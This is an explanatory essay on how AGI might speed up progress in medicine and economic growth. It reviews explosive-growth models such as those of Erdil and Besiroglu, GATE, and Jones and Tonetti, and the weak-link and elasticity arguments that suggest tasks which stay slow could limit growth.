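Medicine is a favourable case for AI because people usually want a cure as soon as somebody has found one. Some of humanity's problems persist because nobody knows how to solve them, but many persist because a solution has not been built and delivered, or because people do not agree on what to do. Most problems have more than one of these causes, though one often dominates.

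**Researchers don't know what causes Alzheimer's disease**, though they know that a protein called beta-amyloid is involved. Amodei thinks that better tools for measuring what happens in the brain would reveal the cause, and that prevention may then be fairly simple. AGI could compare every published result, design those tools and pursue hundreds of theories at once, but it could not make the disease develop faster. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who becomes ill, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease. AGI would probably bring prevention forward by many years, and finding such a sign may be the most valuable thing it could do.

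**Eradicating polio is mainly a problem of delivering the vaccine.** Effective vaccines have existed since the 1950s, and in 2024 Amodei put the number of cases at fewer than 100 a year. AGI could predict where the virus will appear next, plan the routes of vaccination teams and identify villages they have missed. But someone has to carry the vaccine to each child, sometimes through a war zone, and the parents have to accept it. Better planning might save months or years in a campaign that has already lasted decades, but it wouldn't remove these obstacles.

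New knowledge can also make delivery easier. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that works after one dose would make most of those treatments unnecessary. Scientists might also replace millions of treatments with a few releases of mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading the disease. AGI could therefore do more about malaria by inventing easier-to-deliver interventions than by improving the delivery of existing ones. Even so, Amodei guesses that only about half of the health benefits from AI would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

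**Ending London's housing shortage requires agreement.** Teslo points out that people have known how to build houses for centuries, and she blames the shortage on planning rules, misused environmental regulations and opposition from neighbours. AGI could design cheaper buildings, prepare planning applications in minutes and work out how much compensation might win the neighbours over. But it can't settle whether homes for newcomers matter more than the wishes of people who already live there, because more information wouldn't make the two groups want the same thing.

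The neighbours would have AGI too. A resident who now writes a one-page letter of objection could submit 200 pages of expert argument within a day, and the council would have to answer it. If both sides get better at arguing, the council may not decide any sooner.

AGI could do more where people disagree mainly about cost. Amodei expects AI to make limiting climate change much cheaper, which would remove many of the objections to it. A government that refuses to close its coal plants because electricity would become more expensive might agree to close them if clean power cost half as much. Cheaper construction would help less in London, where many objectors don't want new buildings there however little they cost.

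## How AGI could make the economy grow much faster

AGI could speed up economic growth just by doing work that people do now, even if it solved no new problems. A country can't produce more workers at will, but if computers can do workers' jobs, firms can expand the workforce as fast as they can pay to build more computers.

This is the main argument for explosive growth, commonly defined as growth of 30 per cent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that the world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 per cent, it would double every two to three years.

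### More machines for the same workers

A bakery with ten bakers gets a lot out of its second oven but almost nothing out of its twentieth, because nobody is free to use it. An economy that adds capital to a fixed workforce has the same trouble. Its capital grows each year by

growth = s × (Y / K) − d

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y / K is output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out. If people save 25 per cent, output is one third of capital and 5 per cent of capital wears out, growth is 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3 per cent a year.

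With a fixed workforce and no new technology, this can't last. In the textbook formula with α at one third, doubling capital raises output by only 26 per cent, so output per unit of capital falls. Once that ratio falls to one fifth, savings only just replace what wears out, and growth stops. By then capital has slightly more than doubled, but output has risen by 29 per cent. Rich countries have kept growing because their technology also improved and their workforces usually grew.

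### Machines that replace workers

Suppose instead that machines can do every job. Building a second factory with its own machines and AI workers would then double both capital and output. Output per unit of capital stays at one third, and the economy keeps growing at 3.3 per cent, which is about as fast as the world economy has grown since 1900. So replacing labour stops growth from fading but doesn't by itself make it fast.

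The machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce. When output is one third of capital, machines take three years to produce as much as they cost. If they took one year, output would equal capital and the economy would grow by 25% − 5%, or 20% a year. Growth of 30% would require output of 1.4 times capital, so machines would have to take less than nine months to produce as much as they cost.

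Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined whether AI workers could be that cheap. They combined the price of chips with an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, and got about $15,000 per worker. In their model, the economy invests in AI workers and in ordinary capital such as buildings, and technology never improves. If the saving rate is 25 per cent and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, their formula gives the following results.

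| Cost of one AI worker | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| $27,000 | 1.0 | 20% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |

The first row is plausible because some estimates of how much computing the brain does are ten times higher. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth look unlikely at 2023 prices, but they note that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, so it should fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

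The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body, which AGI would need to replace people in all work. An industrial robot cost about $100,000 at the time of that estimate, and giving one to every AI worker would cut growth from 33 to about 4 per cent. The lower figure is too pessimistic, since many jobs don't need a robot and mass production should make robots cheaper.

The short life of chips may matter more. The $15,000 estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, so an AI workforce would wear out much faster than buildings. If all capital wore out at 30 per cent a year, growth in the last row would be about 8 per cent. To get back to 30 per cent, people would have to save about 40 per cent of output, as some East Asian countries have done. Growth well above today's therefore looks quite achievable if machines can do nearly all work, but 30 per cent growth would require several of these numbers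 to be favourable at once.

### Output that pays for research

Growth can be even faster if some of the extra output funds research. Before about 1900, population growth created this kind of feedback loop. Better farming fed more people, some of them had useful ideas, and these ideas raised output again. The 1960 model that implied an infinite population by 2026 described much the same loop. The loop broke because families had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer led to more people. Machines could restore it, since their owners would keep building them as long as doing so was profitable.

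A rough calculation shows why growth could speed up if machines did all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate, drawn from Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity, that 1 per cent more research effort eventually raises productivity in the US economy by about 0.32 per cent. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent and the country spends 1 per cent more on both capital and research. If people still do the work, the extra capital adds about 0.3 per cent to output and the extra research adds 0.32, for a total of 0.62 per cent. Each round of growth is smaller than the last, so the effect dies out. If machines do all the work, having 1 per cent more of them adds 1 per cent to output and the research again adds 0.32, for a total of 1.32 per cent. Each round is then larger than the last, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

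The loop could accelerate growth even if land or some other fixed input held output back somewhat. If doubling the number of machines produced only 1.6 times as much output, growth would still be on the border of accelerating.

The theory also fits some history. Growth sped up over the centuries when food limited population, and it stopped speeding up in the middle of the twentieth century, when population growth slowed in richer countries. Long-run growth has never been much faster than the fastest population growth, about 3 per cent a year. But the figures for distant centuries are unreliable, and some economists attribute more of the growth to institutions such as secure property rights. If they are right, adding researchers might achieve less than the formula suggests.

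### Several kinds of research at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, including AI software and computer chips. A better chip lets a firm run more AI workers for the same money. Those workers can improve software, other products and the next chip, and the extra output pays for more research in all these areas. Together, the sectors may sustain an acceleration even if none could alone, like the two laboratories in Burtsev's example.

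Growth becomes explosive in this model if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. Davidson and colleagues call growth "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, even if that rate starts well below 30 per cent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary of the work, explains that whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology sector, and how many tasks AI has taken over.

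If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough. At 8 per cent, the economy's steady growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research has several times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because extra effort in chip research has produced unusually large gains.

In one simulation, AI took over all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and output became infinite within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so the sensible reading is that growth would get very fast until something not included in the model stopped it.

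These thresholds are low partly because the basic model has no bottlenecks. In an economy where labour is the only input and AI does 13 per cent of the tasks, the model's formula implies that a thousand times as many AI workers would raise output about 2.5-fold, and that each further thousandfold increase would do the same, without limit. If the other 87 per cent of tasks held output back, each thousandfold increase would raise output by less than the last. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach extreme growth.

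The 8 per cent figure may become a useful test. American employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for less than 5 per cent of a 40-hour week, and it presumably did only part of their work in that time. The lack of faster growth so far is therefore no evidence against the model. If AI came to do a tenth of the economy's tasks and growth still hadn't moved, the basic version would be in serious trouble. (One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

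### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for faster growth: the growing AI workforce, the research loop, and a possible one-off jump in output as AI quickly takes over many tasks. If AI could do 90 per cent of tasks in almost unlimited quantity, people and other resources could move to the remaining 10 per cent. If those tasks were a moderate bottleneck, output would rise about 100-fold. Growth would average 58 per cent a year if the rise took ten years, but less than 10 per cent if it took fifty. They trust the argument about a one-off jump less than the other two, because nobody knows how many tasks would remain or how long the change would take.

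They then consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen and judge how likely each is to prevent it. Their judgements assume AI that can replace people in nearly all work.

| Counterargument | Reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are so large that restrictions probably won't last everywhere | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land more than 60-fold | 10–33% |
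| AI takes over tasks too slowly | The change would probably take 30 to 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most output | 10–33% |
| Firms can't get AI to do reliably what they want | People would have to supervise some work, but probably not enough of it to matter | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Errors in GDP usually go both ways, and free online services add little | 10–33% |
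| Research is harder than it looks | A growing AI workforce could be enough without better technology | 1–10% |
| People prefer to buy from people | This probably applies to only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks | 1–10% |
| Electricity and computers didn't speed up growth | Neither let firms build workers | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | The economy is still very far from these limits | 1–10% |

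If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be between 9 and 57 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect them to be correlated to some extent, which makes it more likely that all nine fail. For example, if large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they may get round both an energy shortage and a difficult research problem.

Overall, they judge that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (a 33 to 66 per cent chance). They call any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low.

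Erdil and Besiroglu are probably too relaxed about regulation. Their historical example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans. But those rules were meant to keep machines from foreigners who wanted them, whereas rules on AI would often restrict its use at home, where voters may support them. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, and governments have held it back for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI would be worth far more than nuclear power and would also bring military advantage, so a country that refused it would fall behind its rivals. This is a good reason to doubt that every country would refuse, but world output could still grow much more slowly if several of the largest economies did.

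Erdil and Besiroglu have a stronger answer on land and energy. At 30 per cent a year, output takes about 18 years to grow 100-fold, so even if land and energy use rose in step with output, explosive growth could go on for more than a decade before either ran out. It is less certain that people could build fast enough. China has kept up growth of about 10 per cent a year for long periods, with peaks of about 15 per cent. Explosive growth would require building twice as fast as at those peaks, which Erdil and Besiroglu think is feasible with AI's help.

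### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the main parts of the argument into a computer model. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms. These let AI take over more tasks and let firms run more AI workers, so output rises and pays for further investment. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses the level of investment that makes people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

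Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the standard settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has taken over only 30 per cent of tasks, and reaches 30 per cent a year when AI does 50 to 70 per cent. The same settings give growth of 23 per cent for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call "extremely unlikely". Their doubt looks justified, because advanced economies were still growing at around 2 per cent in late 2026.

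Much of the error comes from investment. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Spending that much makes sense if the planner knows that AI will take over work that pays people about $50 trillion a year, because making this happen even slightly sooner is worth trillions. Real investors don't know this, and they would keep only part of the benefit.

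To make the model more realistic, Potlogea and Ho let AI developers capture less of the value of their research, gave investors an even chance that AI could never do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and assumed that people who lost their jobs to AI never moved to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI did 40 per cent of tasks, and it became explosive around the point of full automation. The first two changes cut the planner's initial investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, still far more than people actually invest.

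They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to distrust the model, because a model that is so wrong about investment will also be wrong about how many AI workers there will be at a given time. The results for a given share of automated tasks are somewhat more believable, since they don't depend on the date. But they still assume enormous investment, and fewer chips would mean fewer AI workers and less growth.

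GATE can show which assumptions matter, as when those three changes slowed growth without bringing it back to normal, but not whether it has left out other obstacles. It omits the time firms need to learn to use AI, and it treats manual and intellectual tasks alike, so it doesn't capture how hard robots may be to build. It also omits technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident either way, though they find confident sceptics harder to understand than confident believers.

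The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes a similar complaint about the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, calling them useful thought experiments but "limited methodologically".

### What past growth can show

No economy has ever come near 30 per cent growth from new technology. Benjamin Jones, the economist who modelled the slow steps in research, made this objection in comments on Davidson's report in 2021. China's growth was far slower and relied heavily on technology that other countries had already developed.

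Davidson argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 per cent a year, another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03 per cent, growth has risen 100-fold, and the same reasoning would make 300 per cent a year plausible. He said history instead shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

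If incomes grew by 30 per cent a year, people would be about 700 times as rich after 25 years, which Jones rounds up to 1,000. Income per person in the United States is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so he thinks people would have to repeat all the progress in history ten times. This exaggerates a little, because growth multiplies. A 700-fold rise is a hundredfold rise followed by a sevenfold one, which is less than two repeats of that progress. But even one repeat within 25 years would mean replacing most buildings, machines and skills, and their owners would resist.

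Davidson answered by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, so it could reach 3 per cent. The other calls this absurd because the economy would double every 25 years or so, and he turns out to be wrong. Davidson added that much of the growth wouldn't need new inventions. Average output per person in the world is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume $1 million worth a year. Giving everyone that standard of living would require output to rise 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30 per cent growth a year. It would still require an enormous amount of building, and some goods, such as houses by the sea, can't be provided for everyone.

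The imaginary conversation shows that a growth rate isn't impossible just because nobody has seen it, but not that 30 per cent is likely. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has sped up about 30-fold since the early days of farming, and that a new limit appeared along the way because people could not or would not have children fast enough. Assuming one new limit for every 30-fold rise, they estimate a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth rises tenfold again. They then lower that estimate because they can't find a limit that looks strong enough to prevent that rise.

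The best reason to expect much faster growth than in the past is that machines could add to the workforce without being limited by the rate of human reproduction. The world's stock of AI computing power has lately more than tripled each year, far faster than the population has ever grown. But AI chips are still a small part of the economy, and the rest of the economy pays for them. Once they became a large part, their number could keep tripling only if output grew almost as fast.

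## How tasks that stay slow would hold growth back

Machines can multiply faster than people, but growth also depends on the work that machines don't take over. Even a small part of the economy's necessary work can limit total output if it stays as slow as it is now, however cheap the rest becomes.

Much of the disagreement among economists is about how much slow tasks would hold growth back. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

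### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the simplest sceptical calculation. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by only 0.66 per cent over ten years. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two estimates.

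| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would find it profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years (the product of the four) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The formula sensibly weights the saving on each task by that task's share of all costs. If a task accounts for 1 per cent of costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy saves 0.1 per cent. The formula adds up these savings to get the total, and it includes labour's share because the AI saves only on labour.

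Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic about all four numbers. Multiplied together, these moderate differences raise the estimated gain from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 0.68. The evidence so far is closer to Acemoglu's figure. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a gain of about 0.1 percentage points a year, but they expected nearly half a point a year over the next three years, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's figure.

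Neither estimate describes AGI. The first two numbers depend on what chatbots can do and on what firms will pay for them, whereas AGI could by definition do all intellectual work. The rule also works only for small savings. If AI could do every task, every firm used it, and it cut labour costs by 100 per cent, the rule would give a rise in TFP of 57 per cent, which is labour's share, even though labour would be free. The rule also leaves out any discoveries AGI might make. So even if Acemoglu is right about chatbots, we can infer little about AGI from his estimate. Sceptics of rapid growth would need to explain why even very large savings might add little to output.

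### Weak links

A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) cites the space shuttle Challenger, which a single faulty seal destroyed even though most of its other parts worked. He uses the same idea to explain why radiologists are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. If software reads the scans, the rest of a radiologist's job still needs a person, and each radiologist can handle more patients.

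Jones's main example for the economy as a whole is computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve a system of equations very quickly, but Jones points out that someone still has to decide which equations are worth solving.

Spending also shifts towards the tasks that stay slow. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on things like childcare and live music, which take about as many hours of work as they did fifty years ago. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

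Baumol's effect slows growth because GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth rates of different industries, weighted by spending on each. Suppose AI makes half of the economy grow by 30 per cent a year while the other half grows by 1 per cent. GDP grows by 15.5 per cent in the first year. But prices in the fast half fall, and people don't buy proportionally more of things like tax returns when they get cheaper, so that half's share of spending shrinks. Once its share falls to a tenth, GDP grows by only 3.9 per cent a year, even though the fast industries still grow by 30 per cent. This takes about nine years if the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5.

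### How much free work is worth

One can work out the effect of weak links exactly for an extreme case, in which AI makes some tasks completely free and changes nothing else. Let X be the amount of work done on those tasks and Z the amount done on all others. A standard formula for output Y is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + b × Z^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and b measure how important the two groups are, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As X becomes enormous, the first term on the right therefore shrinks to nothing, and only the second remains.

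Let s be the share of spending that went on the tasks before they became free. In a competitive market, the other tasks' share, 1 − s, equals the second term divided by the left-hand side. The left-hand side therefore falls to 1 − s times its old value, and since its exponent is negative, output itself rises:

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
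|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 33% | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

The 2 per cent row is Charles Jones's example of free software. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so if AI wrote unlimited amounts of it for free, GDP would rise by only about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. The gain is small because the economy also needs work that software doesn't do, such as building houses and looking after patients.

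In a larger case, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suppose that AI makes half of all labour free, namely the half that people could do remotely at a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, they print a gain of 18 per cent, though their formula gives 19. (Making half of the economy free at an elasticity of 0.2 also gives 19 per cent, but that is a coincidence.)

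These gains are small partly because the formula holds the other tasks fixed. If software did all the accounts, accountants would look for other work, and their equipment could be used elsewhere too. Suppose everything that went into the free tasks moved to the others and was just as productive there. The other tasks would then expand by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and output would rise to (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times its old level. Jones and Tonetti's gain of 19 per cent would become 78 per cent. If 90 per cent of the economy were free at an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise 100-fold instead of tenfold, which matches the one-off jump Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so gains in the first few years would probably be nearer the lower figures.

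### Evidence on the elasticity

The results in the table depend heavily on σ, the elasticity between tasks. Nobody has measured it across the whole economy, so Jones and Tonetti rely on indirect evidence from the many estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other. Gechert and colleagues, who combined earlier estimates, put the average at 0.3. Young found 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these figures, because firms can also replace labour by handing whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are. They set σ at 0.3.

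Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce such a fall. But the figures come from a 2024 release, which predates most of the recent spending on AI data centres, and a lasting rise in computers' share would count against a low elasticity.

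Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers. Making a third of the economy free adds 19 per cent to output if the elasticity is 0.3 and 50 per cent if it is 0.5.

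All these estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and wages. They may be a poor guide to a world in which some tasks cost nothing, because people would have much stronger reasons to reorganise their work around the cheap tasks. For example, a bank that can't make its cashiers faster can reduce the number it needs by letting customers pay by card. Still, the evidence makes an elasticity of 0.8 or more look unlikely for the economy as a whole, and most of the very large numbers in the table depend on an elasticity that high.

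### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also examined how weak links have affected growth in the past. They used official American data from 1950 to 2023 on private business and on five industries, including farming, car making and computers. The data don't show which tasks machines had taken over at each date, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry, a hundred for car making, and to judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade.

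By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task doesn't immediately raise productivity. A farmer switches from hired workers to a machine once the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't change costs. Productivity rises afterwards, because newer machines keep getting better at the task while people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

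They then calculated that TFP growth would have been 87 per cent lower if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, people would have spent less and less on those tasks, and the remaining work would have held the economy back. Past growth thus needed new tasks to be automated steadily, which fits the theory of weak links well.

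The size of these effects is much less certain. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that Deep Research reported, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1 points, which largely removes the case for automation as the main source of growth. With σ at 0.5, freezing automation would have reduced TFP growth by 134 per cent, so productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. They also assume that firms first automate the tasks with above-average labour costs, which seems reasonable but has not been tested.

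### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model that combines weak links with the feedback loop between output and research. Research in the model improves machines and lets them take over more tasks. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve.

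In their draft of 29 March 2026, growth in the private business version rises from 2 to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. In the computer version, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

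If machines can never do the last 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 per cent a year, largely by judgement. But in the private business version of their model, the limit on automation makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. Until then, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks they can do, so knowing that machines will never do a particular job is little help in predicting growth this century.

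Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed from draft to draft. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the February draft put the gap between machines and people at five points or more. The March draft put it at three or more. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes a later draft with an elasticity of 0.2, in which growth in the fastest case reaches 13 per cent by 2040. A lower elasticity by itself slows growth, so they have presumably changed other settings too.

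The March draft also gives a result that sceptics rarely mention. Take the intermediate case, in which the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero. Suppose total output rises by 1 per cent and research spending rises with it. In the private business version, the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by about 0.95 per cent. Call this number Φ. If Φ is below one and the population grows at a rate n, growth of output per person eventually settles at

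Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

With n at 1 per cent, this is 19 per cent a year. So even the slow version leads to growth almost ten times as fast as today's, though reaching that rate takes a very long time.

The 19 per cent figure is extremely sensitive to its inputs, however. It would be 9 per cent if Φ were 0.90 and 49 per cent if Φ were 0.98. Korinek and colleagues expect the American labour force to grow by only 0.33 per cent a year, and using that value for n would lower the figure to about 6 per cent. We can't estimate any of these inputs from the evidence precisely enough to choose between such outcomes, so the forecast for the next few decades deserves more attention than the long-run rate.

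Even the forecast for the next few decades may not apply to AGI. Both versions assume that machines take over tasks gradually, at speeds that some industry has reached before, whereas AGI would become able to do all the remaining intellectual tasks at about the same time. The computer version may be the better guide to such a change, but growth is already behind its schedule. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, and advanced economies are still growing at about 2 per cent.

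Korinek and colleagues modelled a much faster change in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15 per cent a year. TFP rises by only 13.4 per cent, because much of the extra output comes from the extra capital that people supply when it earns more. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The scenario also has weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5, so weak links don't rule out growth of 15 per cent a year for a short time if AI takes over enough work quickly enough.

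The scenarios aren't predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. (Anthropic's own institute published the paper.) In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's model as a way to measure the past but doubts that it can predict the future. He points out that it contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes but admits that building a model with them is much harder than suggesting them.

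One change to the model would let inventors aim at the bottlenecks. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines for all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in reality the rewards for improving a task grow as it takes up more of people's spending. If care for the elderly rose from 5 to 50 per cent of all spending, a machine that cut the cost of that care by a tenth would save ten times as large a share of national income as before. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, supports Coey on this point. In its model, when tasks can't easily replace one another, investment flows towards the tasks for which machines have the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

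Strong incentives don't guarantee success, though. Baumol's effect has persisted, and childcare and house building have been expensive for decades, although anyone who could have made them much cheaper would have become very rich. Coey's point is therefore strongest if AGI makes inventors much better at problems on which people have made little progress.

Coey would also add digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model, a kind of labour that firms can increase by spending money. This is the mechanism behind explosive growth, and it would remove the model's main limit on growth, the slow increase in human labour. But machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task the machines can do. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that the model still reserves for people, or if firms could multiply them faster than other machines. The disagreement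 is therefore about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining work.

AI might also change numbers that the model treats as fixed. For example, Jones and Tonetti set the return to research at one third, but Coey suggests that AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If this raised the return to 0.4, Φ in the private business version would rise from 0.95 to 1.14 and growth would become explosive, reversing the model's long-run conclusion.

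It would do little for people alive today, however. Jones and Tonetti estimate the time until income becomes infinite as roughly 1/((Φ − 1) × g), where g is the initial growth rate. With Φ at 1.14 and growth at 2 per cent, that is about 350 years. Explosive growth within a few decades needs a much larger change, such as the one in the computer version, where Φ is about 2.

Finally, Coey suggests that machines and people may do the hardest tasks together. The model assigns each task entirely to one or the other, so better machines never make people better at the tasks that only people can do. But an electrician with an AI that can see the wiring through a camera might find a fault in ten minutes instead of an hour. If AI made people 3 per cent a year better at the tasks that machines never take over, instead of 0.5 per cent, growth would eventually settle near 3 per cent. That would be a real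 improvement on today, though still a tenth of the rate of explosive growth.

Jones still believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with the optimists mostly about whether the change will take five years or thirty.

### What AGI would leave scarce

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades: rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. By definition, AGI could do the negotiation, unless the other side insisted on dealing with a person. The other jobs require a body, and people may want a human to do some of them.

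**Physical work** is the largest remaining limit. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the mental work that AGI would make free accounts for about a third of GDP. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, output would rise by 19 to 50 per cent if the amount of other work stayed the same, and by 78 to 125 per cent if all the displaced people and equipment moved to that work. Even the largest increase, spread over ten years, would add only about 8 percentage points a year to growth, and the boost would then end. AGI without robots could therefore produce a large boom, but probably not explosive growth unless it also made the remaining work much more productive.

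Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. In this view, σ no longer matters much once people stop being the weak links. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software already learns about as well as people do, so most of what remains is ordinary hardware engineering and a great deal of training, and that AGI would help with both. But part of the evidence is METR's time horizons, which are measured mostly on software tasks, and extending them to physical work is a guess. Korinek and colleagues left robotics out of their scenarios, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030.

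**Land and energy** would become the weak links if robots also did the physical work. Suppose they account for 5 per cent of spending, their supply is fixed, and everything else becomes free. Output would rise 20-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 3.6-fold at 0.3. Those limits are far too strict for energy, since people can build many more power stations. Land is harder to expand, especially where people most want to live. Landowners would probably receive a growing share of income, as Baumol's effect implies.

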